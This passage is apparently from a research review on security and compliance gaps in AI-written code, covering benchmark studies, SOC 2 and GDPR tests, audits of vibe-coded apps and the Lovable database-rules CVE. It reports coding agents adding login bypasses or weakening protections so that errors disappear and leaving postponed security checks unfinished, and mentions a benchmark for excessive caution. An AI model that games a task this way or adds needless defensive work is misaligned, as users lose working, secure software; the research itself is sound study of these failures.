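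Guo and colleagues tested something close to that. They ran three coding agents, all using the model Qwen3.6, on 14 sequences of short Python tasks. In each sequence, the agent first wrote working but vulnerable code. The researchers showed it the failing security tests, without naming the weakness, and it repaired the code in 86% of cases. Later they gave it two more tasks with the same type of weakness, one a variant of the repaired task and the other a different problem. The table shows how often the agents wrote working but vulnerable code when these tasks came directly after the repair.

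| What the agent had to go on | Variant of the repaired task | Different task, same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier repair | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| A repair in an earlier session | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| A repair earlier in the same session | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| A repair in an earlier session and its own note | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In a new session, the earlier repair made almost no difference. The agents could have saved the lesson in their instruction files or memory, but none did unprompted. When the researchers asked for a note, it helped as much on variants of the repaired task as keeping the whole conversation did, even after six unrelated tasks. The improvement on different tasks was smaller and not statistically significant. Nearly half the notes mentioned functions or fields of the repaired task, which may be why they didn't help more on different tasks.

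Without any earlier repair, 27.5% of runs produced working but vulnerable code. Adding all 218 of OWASP's general secure coding principles lowered this to 24.2%, and adding only the relevant ones lowered it to 23.3%, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Restating the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand lowered the figure to 16.7%. PRECEPT, the researchers' own system, automates this rewriting. It revises a library of principles after each agent's failures and keeps a revision only if it helps in new runs without breaking working code. With the library, 11.5% of later runs produced working but vulnerable code, compared with 15.0% for agents that relied on their own notes.

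This is the best available evidence on whether agents respect an earlier finding, but it covers only one model and generic weaknesses. Failing tests also differ from review comments, where a reviewer can explain a rule the agent could not have guessed.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team that added a rule to its agents' shared instruction file whenever it accepted a review comment about a mistake that could recur. One reviewer noticed that an agent had created an internal web client without adding it to the project's policy against server-side request forgery. The team then added a rule requiring a policy entry for every new client, and the mistake didn't recur in the next seven sessions.

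Those seven sessions prove little, because the team made no comparison without the rule and the paper doesn't report how often an agent created a new client. Only four of the 11 recorded sessions were mainly for writing code. The team also found that two rules in its file conflicted. One required code to close every resource of a certain type after use, while a later one forbade this for web clients that the framework manages. The team resolved this by narrowing the first rule.

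### Exceptions that apply in only one place

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines why developers reject comments from CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer. Of the rejected comments, 43.3% were false alarms and 23.7% objected to trade-offs the developers had made on purpose. A tool that recorded these trade-offs would stop repeating the same objections, but it could also miss a real flaw that resembles an accepted trade-off.

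*Memoir* (2026) presents a tool designed to avoid reusing old decisions where they no longer apply. It stores earlier decisions that a static-analysis warning was a false alarm. When a similar warning appears, the tool checks whether the reason for the old decision still holds, for instance whether the code that made the input harmless is present here too. It counts the old decision as evidence only if the reason holds. This check may not work for accepted risks, where the flaw is real and the reason for tolerating it may be a fact about one server that appears nowhere in the code.

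*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company-wide store of lessons for coding agents, with a security check on each new entry. The researchers tested the check on 56 invented entries, 33 of which contained a planted risk such as a password or an unsafe coding habit. This test did not measure whether agents later apply entries in the right place.

*ParanoiaEval* (2026) deals more directly with accepted risks. It measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, and under its rules an agent should follow a user's recorded decision to accept a risk. It therefore tests for excessive caution, whereas the mistake with the test server would be to apply the decision too widely.

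No published study appears to measure how often a model carries a security exception into a deployment where nobody accepted the risk. An agent could make this mistake without ever reading the decision that allowed the exception, because it could copy the test server's download function, which has no login check, from the repository. Sun and colleagues found that agents do copy insecure code from elsewhere in a project.

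## Tests against compliance obligations

Some security requirements come from outside the project, through laws, contracts and auditing standards. They often call for specific protective measures, known as controls, such as encryption, access rules or audit logs.

Code can lack a required security control without containing a bug. For example, a program that uploads files to cloud storage without turning on encryption can still store and return every file correctly. Attacking the program would probably not reveal the omission either, because encrypting stored files protects against someone who gains access to the storage itself. The program could therefore pass both functional and security tests but fail an audit that requires encryption.

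Researchers have tested models on three compliance tasks: writing code that meets an obligation, finding violations in existing code, and writing legally required documents. A model that does one of these well may do another badly.

### The SOC 2 study

The SOC 2 auditing standard sets objectives, such as limiting each person's access to what their role needs, and leaves the technical measures to the company and its auditor. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (August 2026), from the compliance software company Vanta, tested whether three of Anthropic's Claude models apply such measures when nobody asks for them.

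There were four tasks:

- a command-line tool that uploads files to S3, Amazon's storage service
- a login service
- the configuration of an Amazon database, written in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure
- a handler for uploaded documents that also stores each user's name and email address

Each model did every task twice, starting in an empty folder each time, which produced 24 programs. The first prompt was neutral. The second added one sentence stating that the data was sensitive and the software was subject to SOC 2, without naming any controls.

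SOC 2 has no official technical checklist, so Vanta wrote one for each task, with 12 to 15 items linked to the standard's criteria. Conformance is the share of items that a program satisfies. Another auditor might choose different items, so a program with 100% conformance might not pass an audit. The table shows conformance with the neutral prompt and with the added sentence.

| Task | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
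|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | 86% → 86% | 79% → 86% | 86% → 89% |
| Database configuration | 77% → 100% | 77% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Document handler | 50% → 92% | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| Storage uploader | 47% → 87% | 47% → 93% | 50% → 100% |

Conformance ranged from 47% to 88% with the neutral prompt and from 86% to 100% when the sentence was added. The paper reports gains of 23 to 50 percentage points, but that range excludes the login service, which gained at most 7 points, and Claude Opus 5's database configuration, which gained 12.

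The choice of model mattered less than the sentence did. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never differed by more than one checklist item. Claude Opus 5 was clearly ahead only on the document handler, where it satisfied three more items with the neutral prompt.

### Why some controls appear without a request

Vanta had predicted that models would protect applications well by default and cloud infrastructure badly. Before running the database configuration test, it registered a forecast of 40% to 60%. The two original models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both scored 77%. That was 30 points higher than the scores for their storage uploaders, although both tasks involved setting up infrastructure.

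Vanta now attributes the results to whether programmers normally include a control when they write that kind of code. Hashing passwords is part of writing a login service, and all the models did it unprompted. A database description in Terraform has named settings for encryption, backups and protection against deletion, and the generated code included those too. The storage uploader was written in Python with Amazon's boto3 library, where one command creates the storage and another uploads the file. Hardening the storage takes four more commands, and nothing fails if the programmer leaves them out.

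This explanation came after the results and is based on four tasks, so it is a hypothesis that the study did not test. It fits the libheif task, where Qwen3.8-Max avoided a memory error just by writing an ordinary loop.

The checklist also causes part of the gap between the two infrastructure tasks. By default, Amazon has encrypted all new S3 storage since January 2023 and blocked public access to it since April 2023. An uploader that never switches on encryption therefore still stores encrypted files on S3, though it might not on another platform. Crediting these two defaults raises the original models' uploaders from 47% to 60% and cuts the gap to 17 points. It would also reduce the average effect of the SOC 2 sentence on those uploaders from 43 points to about 30, assuming the programs written with the sentence already had both protections.

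### What the SOC 2 sentence did not add

With the sentence added, the models included some fairly obscure controls. For example, their database configurations now required encrypted connections and used a customer-managed encryption key. The prompt mentioned neither, so knowledge of these controls must already have been in the models. In Farinha's terms, leaving them out earlier was a specification failure.

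The login service improved much less. Even with the sentence, none of the models provided for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, or included a way to close the accounts of people who leave. The original models also failed an item about security settings for cookies, the small files in which browsers often keep a login. That item arguably didn't apply, because their services didn't use cookies.

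Vanta concludes that instructions have to name such controls individually. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. The company has published a CLAUDE.md instruction file that lists required controls and prohibited practices. It has registered an experiment to test the file but has not yet run it.

Code with a perfect score could still be insecure. With the SOC 2 sentence, Claude Opus 4.8's document handler scored 100% but specified a version of a software library with a publicly recorded vulnerability.

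### Vulnerabilities found with a longer list

The checklists also covered dangerous practices. The first list had four: publicly accessible storage, badly protected passwords, passwords or keys written into the code, and personal data in logs. A search for these found nothing in the first 16 programs. Vanta suspected that the list was too short, so it read the programs, added five more kinds of flaw, and searched the same files again.

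This time it found three flaws, all in document handlers written from the neutral prompt. Claude Fable 5's program exposed a debugging console that let an attacker run code on the server, and it let anyone download other people's documents without logging in. Claude Opus 4.8's program also allowed downloads without a login, and one of its pages listed every user's name and email address. The paper reports that three of 16 neutral-prompt programs were vulnerable, but its table lists the flaws in two programs, and only eight of the 16 came from the neutral prompt.

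The first three flaws are real, and readers can check them in the published files. But Vanta extended the list after reading the code, so these three can't show how common such flaws are. A fourth flaw is in Claude Opus 5's database configuration, which skips the final backup when someone deletes a database outside production. It is better evidence because Vanta had finalized the longer list before that model wrote any code. None of the four flaws appeared in the matching programs written with the SOC 2 sentence.

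### How far the SOC 2 results can be trusted

Each score in the table comes from a single program, and models write different code each time they run. One checklist item is worth about seven or eight points, so small differences mean little. The large gains on the storage uploader and the document handler are five or more items for most models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. All three models come from one company, and models from other companies may respond differently.

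Vanta read the code but didn't run it, so the scores don't show whether the programs worked or whether the extra controls broke anything. That could have happened, since Al Mamun and Uddin found that asking Claude Code for secure code lowered its functional pass rate. A pattern-matching script did the first round of scoring, and people then rechecked everything it had failed but only some of what it had passed, so a few scores may be too high.

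The checklists also didn't penalize unnecessary controls, so a model could score well by adding as many protections as possible. The sentence stated both that the data was sensitive and that SOC 2 applied, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Still, few existing experiments come closer to changing only what a request says about the deployment.

The empty folder may have lowered the neutral scores, because a model could treat the task as a demonstration. A mature project might contain either secure or insecure code for the model to imitate.

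Vanta has a commercial interest in the finding that generated code needs compliance checks. But it published the prompts, checklists and programs, so anyone who disagrees with a checklist item can rescore the same code.

### A coding standard with faults in individual lines

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) checked generated code against MISRA C++:2008, a set of rules for C++ in safety-critical systems. Violations ranged from 13 for DeepSeek to 67 for Meta AI. When the researchers pointed out a specific violation, every model corrected it.

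Most MISRA rules concern how to write particular statements, so a reviewer can usually point to the offending line. With SOC 2, the reviewer may have to notice that a line is missing. The models did better in both studies once someone told them which requirements to meet, but correcting one known fault is easier than working out which controls a whole system needs.

### Finding violations of privacy law

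The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested whether automated methods can recognise GDPR violations in existing code. The results don't show whether models would write lawful code.

The benchmark contains 1,951 labelled violations of 23 GDPR articles, from 15 open-source projects. It includes spyware because spyware's violations are clear, and one remote-access tool, AhMyth, accounts for more than half of the labels. Subtler violations in ordinary apps are therefore a small part of the test.

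The first task was to rank the articles that a piece of code violates. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked article was correct.

| Method | Single lines or short passages | Whole files |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o as an agent with search tools | 50.8% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 6.2% |
| Formal-AST, a set of fixed rules | 1.9% | 9.8% |

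The 61.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a method that always answered "Article 6" could be right about half the time. Article 6, which requires a lawful basis for processing data, accounts for 442 of the labels, and the labels cover 887 distinct pieces of code.

The low scores for whole files are harder to interpret. A file counts as violating every article that any part of it violates, so it should have at least as many correct answers as any single line in it. Ran and colleagues attribute the agent's lead to its ability to examine a long file in several steps, but the difficulty of long files alone may not explain why the other scores are so low.

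The second task was to name every article that a piece of code violates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 5.75%, on a measure that penalises both missed articles and wrong ones. The measure weights every article equally, including some with only one example, so it understates performance on the common articles. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

More fundamentally, a line of code often doesn't settle whether the law has been broken. In an example from Ran and colleagues, an app reads a phone's identifier, which could be a lawful security measure or a way to track someone without consent, depending on what the rest of the app does and what the user agreed to. Their own labels don't fully solve this problem, because annotators could miss a consent form elsewhere in the project.

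Some labels are also open to dispute. One line that opens the camera is marked as violating Article 32, on security, because the code doesn't document the processing, but record-keeping falls under Article 30. And since every example is a violation, the benchmark can't show how often a method would flag lawful code.

There is much less evidence on code generation under privacy law. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), a study of Android apps and the duty to collect no more data than necessary, warns that vibe coding may repeat risky patterns if developers check only whether the code works. It also suggests that explicit privacy instructions could help. Both predictions are plausible given the results for security, but no measured rate of violations in generated code supports them.

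### Writing the documents a law requires

Some legal duties require a document as well as code. For high-risk processing, the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment that describes the processing, the risks to the people concerned and the measures to address those risks. EU battery law requires a digital passport with data on a battery's materials and environmental impact. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models write both documents from prompts at four levels of detail, with 20 runs of each combination, for 800 outputs in total.

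The rules for the impact assessment are loose, and the models included different fields from one run to the next. Given the text of the law, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 for consistency, where 1 means that every run contained the same fields. A prompt that listed 21 required items raised this to 0.77. Completeness generally rose as well, though the longest prompt named several of the things the researchers then checked for.

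On average, the assessments covered compliance mechanisms less than half the time. Some models also left out how long the organisation keeps the data, or which risks remain after protective measures are in place. A programmer who relied on such an assessment might never learn that the system has to delete old records.

Battery passports have a fixed template, and most models included nearly all the required information whatever the prompt, but they had much more trouble with the format. Of 400 passports, 63.2% matched the basic technical schema, but only 13 (3.2%) passed the full validator, which also checks how the parts fit together. More detailed prompts lowered the share that matched the schema, from 98% with the text of the regulation to 5% with the most detailed prompt, which added the full template and instructions for extracting the data.

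Bücheler and colleagues used invented cases and several small models, so stronger models might do better on real ones. The study also tested no software, and even a complete impact assessment wouldn't show that the software does what it describes.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected software and devices supplied commercially in the EU. Many of these requirements depend on a written risk assessment, so that document directly affects what the code must do.

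Under Article 13, the manufacturer must assess the risks from the product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, taking into account the conditions of use, such as where the product will run and what it has to protect. This covers much of what a threat model contains. Annex I then lists requirements that the product must meet "where applicable", on the basis of that assessment. They include protection against unauthorised access, confidentiality of stored data, and limits on how much data the product processes. If a requirement doesn't apply, the manufacturer must justify this in the technical documentation.

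The same download function can therefore carry different duties, and its code may not show which ones apply. The Act doesn't cover a private script that nobody supplies commercially. If a company sells an app that fetches reports through the function, the server part can count as part of the product, even though it runs on the company's own machines. The Act doesn't cover websites that don't support such a product, or medical devices covered by the EU's separate medical device regulation.

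The details of a familiar control can differ between laws. The Act requires products to record relevant activity, such as access to data, and to let the user opt out. An agent that copied the logging code from a US hospital's system might omit the opt-out, because the HIPAA rule on recording activity doesn't require one.

The duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The main requirements for design and development apply from 11 December 2027. Breaking them can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

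Products already on the market by that date come under the main requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Such a modification can affect the product's compliance or alter its intended purpose. An agent asked to add a feature to an old product could trigger duties that the original code never had to meet, and nothing in the request might indicate this.

In July 2026, the European Commission issued non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, with 67 examples, on questions such as risk assessment and what counts as a substantial modification (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Technical standards should make the Act's requirements more concrete. The first were scheduled for the third quarter of 2026 and more for October 2027 (timeline on the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page).

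These standards could give researchers a firmer basis for checklists than Vanta had with SOC 2. A fair test would still have to give the model the manufacturer's risk assessment, because without it a program could be correct whether or not it encrypts its stored data.

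## Audits of applications in use

Most of the studies so far tested code that models wrote for an experiment. An audit examines software that people have already put online, so it can show which requirements agents miss when ordinary users make the requests. But researchers have to work out afterwards who wrote the code and what the user asked for.

The most detailed audit is by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by coding agents and audited 200 that were online. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one.

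### How the researchers established authorship

Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a platform that builds web applications from descriptions. Claude Code keeps its settings in a folder called ".claude", and pages made with Lovable have "Lovable" in their author tag. The search found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after the researchers removed those that were very small, very large, poorly documented or not applications.

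Many of these projects could still have been mostly human work, so the researchers examined their commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Agents often sign their commits, for example with a line that lists Claude as co-author. The researchers kept a project only if its first commit was signed this way and signed commits made up at least 90% of both its commits and its code. They found significant human-written logic in projects below that threshold.

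A signature shows that an agent made the commit, but not how closely the user directed the agent. An experienced programmer who planned every permission and had Claude Code write the checks would count as a vibe coder here. People who turn the signatures off are not counted.

The median application had 8,254 lines of code and took about eight days from first commit to last. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew their 200 at random from this group. An application with a working address may still have no users, and some of the 200 may be demonstrations with invented data, where a missing login harms nobody.

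### How they confirmed the flaws

Two agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each searched every application for flaws twice, with a different set of auditing instructions each time. Together they produced 11,150 reports. Merging the duplicates and keeping only flaws that AI-written commits had introduced left 2,125 candidates.

Another agent then checked whether outside input could reach the dangerous code, and tried to build a harmless test attack on the live application. This left 1,287 candidates. Two authors independently read the code for each one and checked the live site. A flaw counted only if both judged it exploitable. The two reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87.

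With this much checking, few of the 1,186 are likely to be false alarms. But "exploitable" must have been used broadly, because 64 of them are failures to log security events, which make an attack harder to notice but don't give an attacker a way in.

The audit could also have missed flaws. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 applications without seeing the audit's results and found nothing new, but with so small a sample, up to 15% of all applications could contain a flaw that such a review would find. The auditing system found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application. This result may overstate how well the system finds less familiar flaws, because many of Juice Shop's flaws have been public for years and the models may have learned about them in training.

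### Common and often serious flaws

Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws in 64% of the applications. More than three-quarters of these flaws were in server-side code. Injection affected 54% of the applications, and authentication failures affected 51.5%. The authors rated about two-thirds of all the flaws critical or high. One application, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information, and an attacker could also have run commands on its server and taken full control of it.

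Larger applications had more flaws in total but fewer per line of code. Applications with up to 5,000 lines averaged 0.85 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.22 for those with more than 20,000.

These figures don't show that agents write less secure applications than people do, because the study has no matched group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues include industry figures from OWASP but warn against comparing them directly with their own, since the two datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. In OWASP's data, broken access control appears in 3.74% of applications, much lower than the study's own rate.

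*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) observes that security benchmarks typically lack a matched human baseline and that direct comparisons remain narrow. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares agents' pull requests with human pull requests from the same repositories, but that approach doesn't transfer easily to applications in which people wrote almost none of the code. A fair test would apply the same audit to human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose, including hobby projects that one person finished in a week.

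The sample is also limited to open-source projects on GitHub. A company's internal application may have had a security review before launch, or it may hold more sensitive data and have had no review. The audit doesn't show which is more typical.

### Eight ways the flaws arose

Two of the authors looked for the cause of each flaw by reading the vulnerable code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments. They described the causes in their own words, merged similar descriptions into eight "failure modes" and grouped these as defects of memory, objective and knowledge.

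| Class | How the flaw arose | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A protection covers only some of the code that needs it | 110 (9.3%) | New routes require a key, 11 old ones don't |
| Memory | A postponed task never gets done | 50 (4.2%) | The login doesn't check the password |
| Objective | The design suits a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) | The browser stores access tokens in an encoding that anyone can reverse |
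| Objective | A fix for an error weakens a protection | 100 (8.4%) | A second login with a fixed password avoids an error in the first |
| Knowledge | The request doesn't mention a necessary security rule | 658 (55.5%) | A page displays text from an outside service without making it safe |
| Knowledge | A security step is left to the user | 72 (6.1%) | The user publishes database backups along with the code |
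| Knowledge | The code relies on an invented technical fact | 13 (1.1%) | The encryption calls a function that doesn't exist |
| Knowledge | The instructions are insecure | 9 (0.8%) | An instruction file tells the agent to hide a secret key with a Caesar cipher |

In the first example, the agent wrote a check that rejects requests without a valid key, but applied it only to a new group of routes. Eleven older routes, including one for transcribing audio, stayed open to anyone. In another case, an agent added a new route without a check that the rest of the project already had. These 110 flaws also involve implicit requirements, but the codebase contained evidence of those requirements, as it did for most of the CASE-Bench tasks.

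In the login example, the agent sensibly postponed the password check because the database had no password field yet. It left a TODO comment about checking the password later, followed by "For now, just log them in". The application went online in that state, so anyone who entered another user's email address could get into that person's account. Of the 50 flaws from postponed tasks, 90% were of critical or high severity, compared with 58% of flaws where the request left out a rule.

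The objective defects arise in a similar way, except that nobody planned to fix them later. When a login fails during development, the user sees an error and asks for a fix. If the agent adds a way to bypass the login, the error disappears and the application seems better.

The figure of 658 is the audit's main evidence on unstated requirements, but it depends on an inference because the researchers had the repositories without users' conversations with the agent. They acknowledge that they could recognise an insecure instruction only if it survived in a file or comment, so the nine cases they attribute to such instructions are a minimum. Some of the 658 may also have resulted from insecure instructions, and in others the user may have stated the security requirement and the agent ignored it.

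The figure also doesn't measure how often agents miss rules particular to one application. Most of the paper's examples are generic, such as hashing passwords and checking input. Others, such as enforcing access on the server, require knowing who may see what. The audit doesn't separate these two kinds of requirement, whereas Yu and colleagues did so with their locality classes.

### Replaying 70 of the flaws

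Deng and colleagues next tested what would have prevented the flaws. They randomly chose 70 of those they could recreate, with several from every failure mode except invented facts. For each, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. Then they checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one came back.

The baseline was GPT-5.6-Terra, OpenAI's middle model of that generation, given a short request like one a non-expert would write. Each of the other seven configurations differed from the baseline in one way. No request revealed the relevant security rule. There were three runs for each flaw in each configuration, 1,680 in total.

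| Configuration | Runs in which the flaw came back, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has a security-hardening skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
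| Detailed professional request | 96 | 45.7% |

A skill is a reusable set of written instructions that an agent can load. The hardening skill and the words "ready for production" each cut the rate by more than half, while asking for good structure or a review made little difference. Flaws from unstated rules make up a smaller share of the sample than of the audit, but this hardly affects the comparison. Weighting each failure mode by its share of the audit's flaws gives rates of about 25% for the baseline, 8% for "ready for production" and 42% for the professional request.

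Like the SOC 2 sentence in Vanta's study, the phrase "ready for production" suggests where the code will run. It doesn't mention security, but it does ask for better work in general. For flaws where the original request had left out a rule, the phrase lowered the rate from 24.2% to 6.1%. The agent must therefore have been capable of avoiding many of these flaws, so "knowledge defect" is a misleading name for them. In Farinha's terms, they look more like specification failures.

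The strongest model did no better than the middle one, differing by a single run, while the weakest was clearly worse. Deng and colleagues conclude that nearly all the conditions they tried reduce vulnerabilities. This is more optimistic than the results in their table, where two of the four reductions were under three points and the professional request increased vulnerabilities more than any other change reduced them.

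The agent had explicitly recognised the risk in 90 of the 434 runs (20.7%) in which the flaw came back. Often it wrote a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of secure code. A professional programmer might act on such a warning, but a vibe coder may never read it. Kabanov saw a similar gap between plans and code.

For 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, results also varied across the three identical runs, so a user who gets secure code once can't count on getting it the next time.

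The baseline rate of 25.7% is a poor estimate of how often agents write vulnerable code in general. Every flaw in the sample had already occurred once, and by chance, some would not recur. The researchers looked only for the original flaw, so a run could count as a success even if it introduced a different one. They also report no functional tests. These differences, and the harder tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, help explain why GPT-5.6-Sol looks so much better in this study than on that benchmark.

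### Why a more detailed request could make things worse

All seven failure modes were more common with the professional request. Agents left security steps to the user in seven of 12 runs, up from one of 12. After reading the agents' traces, Deng and colleagues concluded that detailed technical instructions led the agents to follow the request more literally and use less of their own judgement about security. Kimi-K3 behaved similarly when given the long specifications in the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

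The details could also have caused some of the damage. The researchers based each request on a change that had originally contained a flaw, so a more detailed request is more likely to describe the flaw as well. For example, if the original application kept access tokens in the browser, a technical request might specify that location, whereas a short request to keep users logged in would leave the agent free to store the tokens on the server. Omitting the security rule avoids hinting at the defence, but the request can still lead the agent to the vulnerable design.

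Other experiments found that more informative requests helped. Wang and colleagues reported far fewer access-control flaws with clear, complete requests than with vague ones. Their clear requests explained what the code was for, while the professional requests in the replay experiment added technical instructions. An agent can infer who should be kept out of a page if the request says it is for a patient's own records, but not if the request only says which library to use. This difference could explain why the two results differ, but nobody has tested it by keeping requests the same length and changing only the kind of detail they contain.

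Detailed security requirements seem to help, though they have some drawbacks. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex built 400 web applications from 100 descriptions, with and without a paragraph of specific security requirements. Adding the paragraph reduced the problems reported by automatic scanners by about a third for each tool. Serious problems in the code the tools wrote themselves fell by nearly half.

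But the applications built from requests with the paragraph also declared about twice as many outside libraries, and these brought in more components with serious known vulnerabilities. The same paragraph went into every request, even one for a page that only greets a visitor by name, so agents were told to hash passwords for applications that had none. They often added login and session code to applications without users. Nobody confirmed the scanner reports with an attack, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

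Deng and colleagues advise users to state security requirements but not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. The replay results support the advice about technical details only if the details themselves caused the increase, rather than the way the researchers wrote them.

### Missing database rules in Lovable applications

The best-known case of a missing requirement in vibe-coded software involves applications built with Lovable. They run mostly in the visitor's browser and often keep their data in Supabase, an online database service. The browser sends requests straight to the database with a key that is public by design. Row-level security protects the data with rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Without those rules, the application still works normally, but a visitor can edit a request and receive the whole table.

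*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes the discovery of inadequate database access rules in March 2025 on Linkable, a site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. A modified request returned the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in a Lovable showcase and tried the same kind of request. The script found 303 database addresses with inadequate rules across 170 projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services.

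The script checked only home pages and never logged in, so it could have missed many more. But a table that anyone can read may be public on purpose, and a script can't distinguish a product list from a customer list without information about what the application is for.

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. According to Palmer, it checked whether a table had any access rule, not whether the rule was correct. Having a rule was not enough to protect Linkable. By May, its database applied rules to logged-in users, but anyone could bypass them by removing the login information from a request. Palmer did this to add a record marked as paid without paying.

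The disclosure to Lovable and Supabase said that the rules might be missing or too weak "unless the user requests such functionality to be enabled". The security of the data therefore depended on users asking for something that many had never heard of. Lovable disputes that this is a flaw in its product. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labeled "disputed" and gives Lovable's reason that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

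That disagreement is about who has to supply the missing requirement. The customer knows best which data is private but may not know, as Lovable does, that the database needs rules. Deng and colleagues describe the same mismatch in knowledge when discussing the 72 flaws that arose from steps left to the user.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10, while NVD had not published its own assessment. Palmer and Low worked at Replit, which competes with Lovable in selling AI coding agents. But a Palantir engineer independently found and publicised the same problem in April.

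### Counting vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

The Lovable CVE is unusual because it covers a pattern in many generated sites. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have been counting how many of the more typical CVEs come from AI-written code. The university's April 2026 news release, *Bad Vibes*, reports 74 confirmed cases among more than 43,000 security advisories. Fourteen of these cases were critical and 25 were high severity.

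To make its count, the Vibe Security Radar looks for the commit that fixed the flaw in each advisory, then uses the repository's history to find the commit that introduced it. If that commit has the signature of an AI tool, the Radar uses a language model to assess whether it caused the flaw. Unlike Deng and colleagues' audit, this method includes projects that people and agents wrote together, but it finds only flaws that someone has already reported and repaired.

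One case is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can contact through chat services. It had a list of users who were allowed to give it instructions, but it accepted a match on a user's display name, which anyone can change, so an attacker could get in by copying a permitted user's name. The feature would have passed any ordinary test, because permitted users got in and people with other names did not.

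The front page of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* gives a slightly different snapshot, listing 78 cases up to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high severity. The system could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned, so it could not determine who wrote the vulnerable code in the rest.

Dividing 74 by 43,000 would give a meaningless share. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the remaining cases are those in which the team could not detect AI involvement, and they may or may not be human work. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely vibe-coded, but most of its AI signatures are gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the count. His estimate could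 be well off for software in general, because he extrapolated from projects with unusually many missing signatures.

The count rose from about 18 in the last seven months covered in 2025 to 56 in the first three months of 2026, with 35 in March alone. Agents wrote much more code over that period, so the count would have risen even if the code had been as safe as before. The researchers would need to know how much AI-written code was in use each month to tell whether it is getting less safe, and the same missing signatures make that hard to measure.

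## Training experiments

Deng and colleagues replayed old vibe-coding requests and found that adding "ready for production" prevented many of the security flaws, so the agent must already have been able to avoid them. Several research groups have tried to train models to avoid such flaws by default, even when users never mention security.

### What developers say they want

Large developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revision under which OpenAI's models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the best evidence of it. OpenAI argues that more capable models must use their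 own judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

A request for a download function that doesn't specify who may read the files is one such case. But the Model Spec states an aim, and only tests can show whether models achieve it. Most of the working programs GPT-5.6-Sol wrote in the Last Secure Code Benchmark were vulnerable, but the model came out before the October revision, so this result can't be used to judge the revision's effect.

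### Comparing a more secure agent with a less secure one

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to meet implicit security requirements. To decide what to teach it, they first compared two agents on SusVibes, using the same agent framework. GPT-5.6-Sol was more secure than Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model.

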